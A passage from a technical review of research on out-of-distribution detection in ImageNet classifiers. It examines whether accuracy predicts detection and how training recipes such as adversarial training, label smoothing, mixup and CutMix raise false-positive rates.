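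Next came ID ranking ability, the AUROC for telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones (failure detection). The order of the two predictors reversed when Galil and colleagues looked only at the most accurate fifth of the models, about 105 networks:

| Predictor of OOD detection | All 525 models | Most accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 to 0.73 (levels 0 to 8) | 0.34 to 0.43 |
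| ID ranking ability | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Strong classifiers can differ a lot in ranking ability. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a companion study of 523 ImageNet models, one vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about. A large EfficientNet could not reach 99% on any share of the images.

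The metrics don't guarantee a correlation between OOD detection and the ability to rank correct predictions above mistakes, because giving mistakes lower scores improves the ranking but makes OOD detection worse. A more likely cause of the correlation is that some networks consistently give high top probabilities to images they classify correctly, which helps with both tasks.

ID ranking is convenient for choosing a model because it needs only a labelled test set and no OOD images. However, it is useful only for comparing models under the same detector, because GRAM, for example, detects OOD images well but is useless for failure detection.

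### Why a strong correlation says little about a close choice

A correlation shrinks when the models being compared differ less in accuracy, an effect called restriction of range. This is a simpler explanation for the fall from about 0.65 to about 0.4 than the idea that accuracy stops mattering among the best models.

Suppose a survey covers models with accuracies spread evenly from 60% to 88%. Suppose also that each extra point of accuracy adds half a point of AUROC on average, and that everything else about a model, such as its architecture and training recipe, shifts its AUROC with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how the correlation changes as the range of accuracies narrows, and how often the model at the top of the range would be a better detector than the one at the bottom.

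| Accuracy range | Correlation with AUROC | Chance that the most accurate model detects better than the least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 88% | 0.63 | 98% |
| 70% to 88% | 0.46 | 90% |
| 80% to 88% | 0.23 | 71% |
| 80% to 82% | 0.06 | 56% |

In every row, each additional point of accuracy raises expected AUROC by half a point. But practitioners usually choose between models with similar accuracies, such as 80% and 82%, rather than 60% and 88%. A two-point gap in accuracy raises expected AUROC by only one point, while other differences between the models typically change it by several times as much. Picking the more accurate model is then only slightly better than picking at random.

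Researchers who study entrance exams know this problem well. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with later success. Among the 20% who were admitted, the correlation was 0.37, partly because admission also took school grades into account. A medical school that looked only at its own students would therefore underestimate how well the test predicts success.

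If the slope and the scatter are the same in the narrow group as in the full one, a correlation r shrinks to

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

where k is the narrow group's standard deviation in the predictor divided by the full group's. For the top fifth of a normal distribution, k is about 0.47. Putting in the correlations of 0.60 to 0.73 that Galil and colleagues found for all models gives 0.33 to 0.45, and they observed 0.34 to 0.43. Real accuracies are not normally distributed and the formula is meant for Pearson correlations, so the close match is partly luck. Still, restriction of range is enough to account for the drop, and there is no need to suppose that accuracy loses its effect near the top.

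The same reasoning explains part of the rise in the correlation between ID ranking ability and AUROC. Among models of similar accuracy, accuracy no longer adds variation to AUROC, so other predictors account for a larger share of the variation that remains. If ranking ability and accuracy were unrelated, this would raise correlations from 0.4–0.5 to about 0.5–0.6. The observed correlations reach 0.77, so ranking ability may matter more among strong models than among weak ones.

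In Vaze and colleagues' own results, a small lead in accuracy guarantees little about detection. On a set of bird species, a standard network with the max-logit score had an accuracy of 86.2% and an AUROC of 88.3% on the easier unknown species, while a network trained with ARPL had 85.9% and 83.5%. The 0.3-point difference in accuracy is far too small to explain the 4.8-point difference in AUROC. On ImageNet, the standard network was again slightly more accurate (78.8% against 78.2%), but its AUROC on the easy set was slightly lower (78.7% against 79.3%).

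### Comparing models on different images

Galil and colleagues gave every model its own OOD classes, so two models with the same score at level 5 may have been tested on quite different images. They argue that this is fairer than a shared test because it measures how well each model handles what is difficult for it.

They also prove that the level 10 results carry over to shared images. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 60% on its own hardest classes and model B has 55% on its own. A does at least as well on any other group as on its hardest one, so it must score at least 60% on B's hardest classes, where B scores only 55%. A mirror-image argument works for level 0.

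The proof is more limited than it seems, because B could still beat A on A's hardest classes. If A scored 70% on B's hardest classes and B scored 90% on A's, B would have the better average over the two groups despite ranking lower at level 10. The proof also assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence have the lowest AUROC. This is only roughly true, since AUROC depends on how the scores overlap as well as on their average.

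The argument also does not apply to levels 1 to 9, which supply most of the evidence for accuracy as a predictor. It does apply at level 10, but there accuracy lost much of its predictive power and ID ranking ability was the best predictor. Models kept similar ranks at neighbouring levels, which suggests that the exact choice of classes matters little in the middle of the scale. However, the rankings at level 0 and level 10 had a correlation of only 0.38.

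### What else varied

A larger problem for both surveys is that accurate models differ from inaccurate ones in many other ways, any of which could raise both accuracy and detection. Accurate models tend to be bigger and newer, with more training data and more elaborate training recipes. In Galil and colleagues' data, the correlation between parameter count and AUROC at level 5 was 0.45, and 0.79 within the ResNet family. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the OOD classes.

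The survey's main correlations don't control for differences in training, but Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in a single aspect of training. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, consistently improved detection and had the largest effect at most levels above 3.

Both surveys also relied on few detectors. Vaze and colleagues used MSP, the max-logit score and ARPL's own distance score. Galil and colleagues based their correlations on MSP, which is especially sensitive to classification mistakes and so favours accurate models. They also tried other scores on the same networks, but the benefit varied widely between models.

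### Later findings

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom worked on the first survey, later reported in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that detection improves with accuracy on small datasets but gets worse as accuracy rises on large ones.

Their evidence for either trend is limited because it comes from a handful of training methods. One of these, Outlier Exposure, directly changes detection by training the network on extra images that stand in for unfamiliar ones. Even the small-scale results are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and max-logit as the detection score, standard training had the highest accuracy of three methods (95.45%) but the lowest average AUROC over six OOD datasets (94.38%). Outlier Exposure had an accuracy of 94.16% and an AUROC of 98.58%.

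Krumpl and colleagues avoided the mix of architectures by testing only ResNet-50s. Detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of the original training recipe, then declined slightly. Restriction of range can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but cannot by itself make it negative. If that decline is real, something in the newer training recipes must be making detection worse.

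## One architecture trained 56 ways

Krumpl and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of training. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They paired each network with 21 post-hoc detectors and tested every pair on eight sets of OOD images. None of the recipes was designed to improve OOD detection.

### Why the architecture stays the same

In the surveys of many architectures, differences in model size could account for part of the correlation. Architecture also affects detectors directly, because many of them depend on the typical magnitude and spread of a network's internal activations, which vary between architectures. Two ResNet-50s have the same layers and the same number of weights and features (2,048 features each), so none of these can explain a difference in detection between them.

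Krumpl and colleagues adapted a public collection of networks that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) assembled for *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether visual biases, such as relying on texture more than shape, explain how well a model classifies altered images. Earlier studies had reported such links, but many of the correlations disappeared once the comparison included only ResNet-50s.

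The collection also leaves out networks trained on extra images. Those images could have included the supposedly unknown objects, as happened with some models in the earlier surveys.

### The training recipes

The networks fall into six groups. Each FPR95 below is a network's average over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets.

| Training | Networks | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe (the baseline) | 1 | 76.19% | 42.05% |
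| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.55% to 75.90% | 42.27% to 73.24% |
| Data augmentation | 22 | 60.22% to 78.62% | 40.22% to 58.89% |
| Contrastive and self-supervised learning | 7 | 68.99% to 77.37% | 40.19% to 63.43% |
| Newer full recipes | 10 | 77.45% to 80.92% | 47.52% to 72.55% |
| Random filters | 1 | 74.87% | 66.16% |

The augmentation recipes alter the training images. AugMix, for example, blends several distorted copies of a photograph, and CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another. One network in this group was trained only on stylised copies of ImageNet, in which artistic filters had changed the textures so that they no longer indicated an object's class.

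In the contrastive and self-supervised group, a network first learns features by comparing images, usually without labels, and its last layer then learns to classify images. In the network with random filters, the filters that combine neighbouring pixels keep their random values throughout training.

Nine of the ten newer recipes come from the timm library, and the tenth is TorchVision 2, which was used to train the v2 weights. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes most of the timm recipes, under labels such as A1 and C2. These recipes combine several kinds of augmentation and regularisation, and most also use long training.

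Adversarial training needs more explanation because it accounts for much of the published trend. Very small changes to an image's pixels can make an ordinary network misclassify it. To make a network resist such changes, developers train it on the worst ones they can find. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, whose networks make up this group, state the goal as

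min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and δ the change to the pixels. Each training step has two parts:

1. An attack algorithm searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, without exceeding a size limit ε.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

At ε = 0 no change is allowed, so the network is trained in the ordinary way. A larger limit makes the network more robust but less accurate. When the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ, accuracy falls from 75.90% at ε = 0 to 56.15% at ε = 5.

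### The detectors and OOD images

The 21 detectors include MSP, the max-logit score, energy, KNN and GRAM. Researchers usually choose a detector's default settings on a network trained with the original recipe, which could put other networks at a disadvantage. Krumpl and colleagues therefore retuned the important settings using held-out ID and OOD images.

They sorted the OOD sets into four categories:

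- **Near:** SSB-Hard, which is the hard set from Vaze and colleagues' survey, and NINCO, a set of objects outside the ImageNet classes.
- **Far:** iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).
- **Extreme:** the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST.
- **Synthetic:** artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

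### The published correlations

Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC rises with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe and then slips. Their Spearman correlations between accuracy and AUROC are:

| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Up to the baseline accuracy of 76.19% | 0.38 |
| At or above the baseline accuracy | −0.082 |
| All 56 | 0.04 |

The correlation between accuracy and FPR95 over all networks is −0.04. Lower FPR95 is better, so by this measure too, more accurate networks are very slightly better on the whole. The rise and fall appeared in all four categories of OOD images, although its steepness depended on the detector.

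Krumpl and colleagues use this pattern to reconcile the earlier studies. In their view, the studies that found a positive correlation mostly covered low and moderate accuracies or mixed several architectures, while Wang and colleagues, who reported that detection gets worse as accuracy rises on large datasets, missed the rising part because they compared only a narrow set of models. The explanation is plausible, but it treats the rise and the fall as one curve, even though the networks on the two sides of the baseline differ in more than accuracy.

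### Adversarial training and the rising half

Half of the 30 networks at or below the baseline accuracy are adversarially trained, and they account for most of the rise. Krumpl and colleagues report a correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC within the adversarially trained group, but no significant correlation within the augmentation, self-supervised or newer-recipe groups.

The contrast is sharper in the published averages for each network. Calculated from those averages, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and mean FPR95 is −0.97 for the 15 adversarially trained networks, an almost perfect inverse ranking. For the other 15 networks at or below the baseline, it is −0.43, which is too weak to rule out chance in such a small group.

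The ranking is nearly perfect because these networks, as Gavrikov and Keuper point out, share all their training settings except those of the attack. Raising ε both lowers accuracy and worsens detection.

Extra classification mistakes explain little of the drop in detection performance. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC, averaged over detectors, was about 10 points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. If the same gap holds for the adversarially trained networks, a 20-point loss of accuracy should lower AUROC by about 2 points. But between ε = 0 and ε = 5, mean AUROC fell by 14.5 points, from 88.90% to 74.45%. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also shrinks the margins between logits, which could account for some of the rest.

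Low accuracy harms out-of-distribution detection much less when it isn't caused by adversarial training. The network trained only on stylised images has an accuracy of 60.22% and a mean FPR95 of 47.16%. An adversarially trained network with a slightly higher accuracy, 62.86%, has a mean FPR95 of 65.71%. The rising half of the curve therefore mostly shows the effect of strong adversarial training, which few developers use when they want accuracy on ordinary images.

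### The falling half is steeper than it looks

The published correlation coefficients pool the results of every detector and every category of OOD image. Each network enters the calculation many times, with the same accuracy but very different AUROCs. A correlation of −0.082 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy above the baseline hardly matters.

For the original recipe, the standard deviation of AUROC across detectors and OOD sets is about 10 points. The standard deviation of mean AUROC across the 27 networks at or above the baseline is only about 4 points. Most of the variation in the pooled data therefore comes from the detectors and test images, which brings the correlation with accuracy closer to zero.

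Averaging first removes this variation. The following correlations are calculations from the published averages, with one pair of values per network:

| Networks | Accuracy and mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| All 56 | −0.06 |
| The 30 at or below the baseline | −0.72 |
| The 27 at or above the baseline | +0.52 |

The baseline network belongs to both subgroups. Among the 27 networks at or above the baseline, the more accurate ones tend to accept more OOD images. The same calculation with mean AUROC gives a correlation of −0.58, compared with the published −0.082. The opposite trends in the two subgroups nearly cancel, so the correlation over all 56 networks is close to zero in either calculation.

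Of the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline, only two have a lower mean FPR95: AugMix and AutoAugment, which applies an automatically chosen set of image distortions. All ten newer recipes are more accurate than the baseline, but each has a mean FPR95 at least 5 points higher. TorchVision 2, the most accurate network in the study at 80.92%, has a mean FPR95 of 62.90%, almost 21 points above the baseline.

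The correlation of +0.52 comes largely from the difference between the ten newer recipes and everything else, so it does not mean that accuracy itself harms detection. Without those ten, the correlation among the remaining 17 networks is only +0.09. Those 17 range in accuracy only from 76.19% to 78.62%, so we would expect a weak correlation even if accuracy had some effect. Still, something in the newer recipes could be harming detection, and the data fit that explanation at least as well as they fit harm from accuracy.

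### Networks with nearly the same accuracy

Pairs of networks show how much detection can vary when accuracy barely does.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.32% | 40.19% |
| SwAV | 75.33% | 53.38% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 40.22% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 52.89% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 40.78% |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 72.55% |
| timm C2 | 79.97% | 47.52% |
| timm D | 79.95% | 57.26% |

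The self-supervised methods DINO and SwAV differ in accuracy by 0.01 points, or about five of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, yet their mean FPR95s differ by 13 points. DINO has the lowest mean FPR95 of all 56 networks even though it is less accurate than the baseline. AugMix and A3 differ by only 0.2 points of accuracy, but the share of OOD images that A3 accepts is nearly 32 points higher.

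A large lead in accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. The network trained on stylised images misclassifies four in ten ordinary images, and its accuracy is almost 21 points below that of TorchVision 2, the most accurate network in the study. But its mean FPR95 is nearly 16 points lower, so it detects unfamiliar images better on average.

Chance differences between training runs could explain the small gaps in accuracy. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the A2 recipe 100 times, changing only the random seed, and accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. Retraining two networks that differ by 0.2 points could easily reverse their order.

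Krumpl and colleagues tested one network per recipe, so they could not directly measure how much detection varies between runs. The adversarial group gives a rough idea. Its ε = 0 network was trained normally, much like the baseline, and their mean FPR95s are 42.27% and 42.05%. The networks with ε from 0.01 to 0.05 range from 42.97% to 44.96%, in no consistent order. These figures are consistent with chance differences of two or three points, which are too small to explain the gaps of 10 to 32 points in the table.

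### Calibration error as an alternative

Calibration is a natural candidate to replace accuracy as a guide to OOD detection. Vaze and colleagues had proposed it as the link between classification and detection, and a developer can measure it without any OOD images. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups a classifier's predictions by their top probability and measures the average gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group. If a network is right 80% of the time when its top probability is 90%, the gap for that group is 10 points.

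Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 between ECE and AUROC across all networks. They call ECE a poor proxy for detection performance and attribute the trend almost entirely to adversarial training, where the correlation was −0.33. In the other groups it was between −0.09 and zero.

The same pooling distorts these coefficients. With one average per network, the correlation between ECE and mean AUROC is about −0.56 over all 56 networks. Nearly all of this correlation, which makes calibration look much more useful than accuracy, comes from 15 badly calibrated networks with an ECE above 8%. All 15 have a higher mean FPR95 than the baseline. Among the other 41, the correlation is −0.10.

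A high calibration error is therefore a warning sign, but a low one is only weak evidence that a network detects out-of-distribution inputs well. The network with random filters has an ECE of 2.91%, better than the baseline's 3.62%, but its mean FPR95 is 66.16%. Among the newer recipes, the one with the lower calibration error can also be the worse detector. A3 has an ECE of 6.60% and timm C1 has 22.05%, but C1's mean FPR95 is almost 25 points lower.

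### Averages over 21 detectors

An operator runs one detector, or perhaps a few, and would not deliberately choose one that suits the network badly, but the averages include such detectors. Some detectors rely on activation patterns typical of the original recipe and fail on networks whose training has changed those patterns. Their failures raise a network's mean FPR95 even if another detector would work well on it.

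The correlation of +0.52 holds on average across these 21 detectors. It could be weaker, or absent, for the best detector on each network. Krumpl and colleagues found that the decline above the baseline was large for some detectors and negligible for others, including GRAM.

Which model does better on average also depends on the metric. A3 is worse than TorchVision 2 on mean FPR95 (72.55% against 62.90%, where lower is better) but better on mean AUROC (79.07% against 74.33%, where higher is better).

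### Training on smaller images

A3's very high FPR95 needs particularly careful interpretation because the recipe trains on 160 × 160 pixel images, but Krumpl and colleagues tested every network at 224 × 224. TorchVision 2 has a similar mismatch, with training crops of 176 × 176.

Developers create this mismatch on purpose. Random crops tend to make objects appear larger in training than in testing. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that using larger images at test time corrects for this and can raise accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels was 77.0% accurate at that size and 78.4% at 288 pixels.

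But the change in image size also alters the features. A ResNet-50 averages its last activation map over all positions to produce the feature vector, and a larger image gives a larger map. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test size to 448 pixels, the features became less spread out and contained fewer zeros. The last layer then receives values outside the range it was trained on. That can disturb the many detectors that use the magnitude of the logits or features, even if accuracy does not fall.

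Comparing A3 with timm A2 gives some idea of how much the mismatch could matter. A2 uses the same loss and the same mixup and CutMix settings as A3, but trains at 224 pixels. Its mean FPR95 is 55.11%, about 17 points lower than A3's. That gap cannot be attributed to image size alone, because A2 also trains for 300 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100 and uses more regularisation. A2 is still 13 points worse than the baseline, and training size cannot explain that difference.

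The correlation among accurate networks does not depend on these cases either. Leaving out A3 raises it from +0.52 to about +0.60, because A3 is one of the less accurate of the 27 networks. Leaving out both A3 and TorchVision 2 gives +0.56. In any case, anyone who downloads the v2 weights also gets the mismatch.

### Recipes that change many things at once

Using a single architecture rules out architecture as the cause of differences between the networks, but their training recipes still differ in more than one way at once. Different teams trained the networks, often for different lengths of time. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs and the AutoAugment network for 270, while the standard PyTorch recipe uses 90, so their results reflect longer training as well as augmentation. The collection may also contain a duplicate, since two networks listed under different style-based recipes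 have the same accuracy and ECE to two decimal places and nearly the same mean FPR95 (43.92% and 43.96%).

TorchVision 2 is the most tangled case. PyTorch's breakdown of the recipe lists twelve successive changes, which together raised accuracy by 4.73 points:

| Change | Accuracy gained (points) |
|---|---|
| Longer training | 1.80 |
| Weight-decay tuning | 0.53 |
| Learning-rate changes | 0.36 |
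| Label smoothing | 0.32 |
| TrivialAugment (random image distortions) | 0.31 |
| CutMix | 0.28 |
| Averaging the weights over training | 0.25 |
| Resizing of test images | 0.22 |
| Random erasing of image patches | 0.19 |
| Repeated augmentation | 0.18 |
| Smaller training images | 0.16 |
| Mixup | 0.12 |

The PyTorch team warns that this account is simplified, and each gain depends on which changes came before it. Longer training, for example, would have helped less without the stronger augmentation. Still, label smoothing, mixup and CutMix together added only about 0.7 of the 4.73 points, but among the 22 networks trained with data augmentation, the CutMix network has the highest mean FPR95, at 58.89%, and the mixup network has the third highest, at 52.89%. The changes that improve accuracy are therefore not necessarily the ones that worsen detection.

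## How label smoothing and mixup raise the false-positive rate

Xiong and colleagues tested which parts of the torchvision recipe harm detection by training networks with one added ingredient at a time. They traced most of the damage to label smoothing and mixup, both of which change the labels a network learns from.

### The drop from v1 to v2

The team first compared the two sets of ResNet-50 weights on the five near and far OOD sets that Krumpl and colleagues used. The table averages the near and far results. Accuracy was 76.18% for v1 and 80.92% for v2.

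| Detector | v1 FPR95 | v2 FPR95 | v1 AUROC | v2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 53.02% | 84.75% | 83.02% | 72.84% |
| MSP | 58.57% | 77.25% | 80.63% | 77.01% |
| Energy | 53.48% | 89.98% | 82.68% | 52.88% |
| KNN | 52.50% | 55.09% | 80.64% | 79.91% |

A detector that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score is almost useless on v2. The max-logit score's FPR95 rose from 38.20% to 83.49% on the far sets, which are easier, and from 67.84% to 86.00% on the near sets. KNN doesn't use the logits, and its FPR95 hardly changed.

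Other convolutional networks in torchvision follow the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues found that the max-logit FPR95 rose from 54% to 84% for ResNeXt-50, from 55% to 90% for Wide ResNet-50 and from 58% to 90% for RegNet. For the small MobileNetV2, it rose from 56% to 69%, although v2 was only 0.3 points more accurate.

### How the two techniques change the labels

An ordinary label y gives the right class a value of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share β of that weight and spreads it evenly over all C classes:

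y_smooth = (1 − β)y + β/C

With the usual β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the right class gets 0.9001 and each other class 0.0001.

Mixup blends two training images, x and x′, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x_mix = (1 − λ)x + λx′

y_mix = (1 − λ)y + λy′

With λ = 0.3, a picture of a dog faintly overlaid with a truck gets the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 truck". The training program draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, while α = 1 makes all values equally likely. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and also blends the labels.

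The v2 recipe uses both mixup and CutMix, a combination that Xiong and colleagues call "mixup" in their main text. They set α to 0.2 for mixup and 1 for CutMix. At those settings, the less prominent image gets about 10% of the label on average under mixup and 25% under CutMix.

### One ingredient at a time

For the ablation, the team trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged three runs of each recipe. They used the same five OOD sets as before. The FPR95 values below are again averages of the near and far results.

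| Added to the basic recipe | Accuracy | Max-logit FPR95 | KNN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.37% | 46.9% | 44.7% |
| Label smoothing | 86.87% | 57.8% | 45.0% |
| Mixup alone | 87.11% | 49.0% | 45.9% |
| CutMix alone | 86.30% | 64.0% | 48.5% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.86% | 54.7% | 47.8% |
| Random erasing | 86.54% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| TrivialAugment | 87.04% | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| Weight-decay change | 86.37% | 45.5% | 48.2% |
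| Weight averaging | 86.40% | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Training for 200 epochs, not 100 | 87.01% | 46.8% | 44.9% |
| Full v2 recipe | 88.08% | 69.4% | 45.3% |

With the max-logit score, only the techniques that soften labels raised FPR95 by much. Higher accuracy does not explain the increase, since TrivialAugment added 0.7 points of accuracy without raising FPR95, and CutMix raised FPR95 the most while slightly lowering accuracy.

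Mixup itself did little here. CutMix accounts for most of the effect that the main text attributes to "mixup", partly because it softened the labels more. But CutMix also did worse than mixup when α was 1 for both, with an AUROC of 82.45% against 84.70%.

Testing ingredients one at a time can miss how they interact. Longer training had no effect on its own, but when Xiong and colleagues trained with the full v2 recipe for 200 epochs instead of 100, FPR95 rose from 62.5% to 69.4%. A plausible reason is that the network has more time to fit the softened labels.

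Xiong and colleagues also report that stronger smoothing does more harm, but their figures support this only at the extreme. AUROC fell from 87.0% without smoothing to 84.0% at β = 0.1, the usual, mild setting, and this was most of the total drop. AUROC was slightly higher at β = 0.5 (84.7%) and fell to 81.3% at β = 0.95, where accuracy had also collapsed.

Both techniques also raised the false-positive rate on small images. On CIFAR-100, max-logit FPR95 was 56% with the basic recipe, 59% with label smoothing and 76% with mixup and CutMix. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52%, 90% and 67%. (One table in the supplement swaps the last two figures, but two others list them in this order.) TrivialAugment halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10, to 26%, so changing the images without changing the labels can help.

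In an earlier TinyImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues, by contrast, max-logit AUROC rose by almost five points when they added label smoothing and learning-rate warm-up. Their network had only 20 classes to learn, but that probably doesn't explain the rise, since label smoothing did the most harm on CIFAR-10, which has ten. The warm-up, the network or the choice of unknown classes could be responsible. The harm from label smoothing is well supported for the torchvision recipe, but it may not be universal.

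### Why softer labels lower the largest logit

For an image with label y and predicted probabilities p, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − yⱼ. Training moves against the derivative, so the push on that logit is

yⱼ − pⱼ

With an ordinary label, training pushes the right class's logit by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. This push is always positive, so the logit keeps rising relative to the others, but more and more slowly. With label smoothing, the push is 0.9001 − p. At p = 0.8, smoothing halves the push from 0.2 to 0.1. At p = 0.95, it changes the push from 0.05 to −0.05, so training lowers the logit.

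The balance point is p = 0.9001. If the other 999 classes share the remaining probability equally, the top logit is log(0.9001/0.0001) = 9.1 higher than the others. Smoothing penalises any larger gap, even when the image is very typical of its class.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing holds back the largest logit when the prediction is right but has almost no effect on it when the prediction is wrong. If the largest logit belongs to a wrong class, smoothing changes that class's target from 0 to 0.0001, which very slightly reduces the downward push on the logit.

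Under mixup, the main class of a blended image has a target of 1 − λ, so training stops raising that class's probability once it reaches 1 − λ. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) add in *RegMixup* that the network is almost never trained on an unblended image, so it learns to make low-confidence predictions for all images, including clear photographs of familiar objects.

Xiong and colleagues put the argument into a proposition: in one step of training, label smoothing and mixup raise the largest logit by less than ordinary labels would. The proof is limited in several ways:

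- It compares single steps from the same starting weights. After that step the networks differ, so it does not establish where thousands of steps will lead.
- It ignores the effect that changes to the other logits have on the largest one.
- For label smoothing, it assumes that the largest logit belongs to the right class.
- For mixup, it replaces the loss with an approximation and then relies on an inequality that can fail.

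The last and most serious problem is that the proof doesn't cover confident predictions, which matter most here. With p as the top probability, the proof works only if the sum of pₖ(1 + p log(pₖ/p)) over the other classes is at least zero. For two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × log(1/9)), or about −0.10.

On ImageNet-200, label smoothing and mixup both clearly lowered the largest logits, and by a larger percentage for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution images. Random erasing and TrivialAugment had little effect on these logits.

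### Why uneven shrinkage raises FPR95

A second proposition connects the shrinkage to detection. Suppose the largest logit of every ID image shrinks by a fraction rᵢ, and that of every OOD image by a fraction rₒ. An ID image that started with a score of sᵢ now beats an OOD image that started with sₒ only if

(1 − rᵢ)sᵢ ≥ (1 − rₒ)sₒ

If ID scores shrink by 40% and OOD scores by 20%, an ID image still outscores an OOD image only if its original score was more than 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as large. Pairs in which the ID image originally scored higher by a smaller ratio are no longer ranked correctly, so AUROC falls. FPR95 rises because the threshold shrinks with the ID scores, by a larger percentage than the OOD scores do, so more OOD images exceed it.

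In the invented example from the start of the report, ID scores had a mean of 10 and OOD scores a mean of 6, both with a standard deviation of 2. Shrinking the ID scores by 40% gives a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Shrinking the OOD scores by 20% gives a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The new threshold is 6 − 1.645 × 1.2 = 4.03, which is 0.48 standard deviations below the OOD mean, so about 69% of OOD images score above it.

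| ID scores shrink by | OOD scores shrink by | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.71 | 36% | 92% |
| 40% | 40% | 4.03 | 36% | 92% |
| 40% | 30% | 4.03 | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 20% | 4.03 | 69% | 73% |
| 20% | 40% | 5.37 | 7% | 99% |

Shrinking all of an image's logits by the same factor doesn't change its predicted class, so accuracy is the same in every row. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the ratio (1 − rᵢ)/(1 − rₒ), and both get worse as it falls. The ratio is 1 in the first two rows and 0.75 in the fourth.

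The proof's weak point is its assumption that all images in a group shrink by the same fraction. Xiong and colleagues extend the proof to uneven shrinkage, but only if every ID image shrinks by a larger fraction than every OOD image. Their measurements are averages, so they cannot establish that this condition holds.

Whether softer labels harm detection depends on the whole distribution of scores, not only the means. Suppose the means fall to 6 and 4.8 as before, but the scores also bunch together, with standard deviations of 0.3 for ID images and 0.6 for OOD images. FPR95 would then be 12%, which is better than the original 36%.

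Krumpl and colleagues plotted those distributions for four ResNet-50s from their collection, with iNaturalist as the OOD set:

| Training | Accuracy | Max-logit FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 30.62% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 57.70% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% |

The distributions did become narrower, but ID and OOD scores also moved closer together, and the overlap grew with each row. These results are a useful independent check because other teams had trained the networks, using the full ImageNet. CutMix was again worse than mixup. Mixup did far more harm here than in the ImageNet-200 ablation, perhaps because the networks also differed in mixing strength and training length.

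### Label smoothing and a model's own mistakes

Neither proposition explains why ID logits should shrink more than OOD logits. Xia and colleagues offer a possible reason in their work on selective classification, which applies a threshold to failure detection so that a system withholds labels that are likely to be wrong.

One study trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a simple recipe and changed only the amount of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy but made maximum softmax probability worse at identifying mistakes. When at most 1% of accepted predictions could be wrong, the networks trained with smoothing could accept almost no images. The gradient analysis predicts this, since smoothing limits confidence in correct predictions more than in wrong ones.

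In another test, they mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and kept the 10% of images with the highest MSP. Without smoothing, 13% of the accepted images were sketches, and the network misclassified 6% of those sketches. With smoothing at β = 0.3, 26% of the accepted images were sketches, and it misclassified 27% of them. The sketches look unlike the training images but are not OOD, because they show known classes. Smoothing moved them up the MSP ranking relative to the photographs, as expected if it mainly suppresses the logits of images the network is likely to classify correctly.

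The evidence is indirect, because Xia and colleagues left OOD detection to future work, and Xiong and colleagues caution that poor failure detection does not imply poor OOD detection. Still, the same uneven suppression could explain both poor failure detection and poor OOD detection.

Xia and colleagues also tested a repair that needs no retraining. It replaces MSP with the largest logit divided by the overall size of the logit vector:

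S(x) = maxⱼ vⱼ / (Σⱼ |vⱼ|^q)^(1/q)

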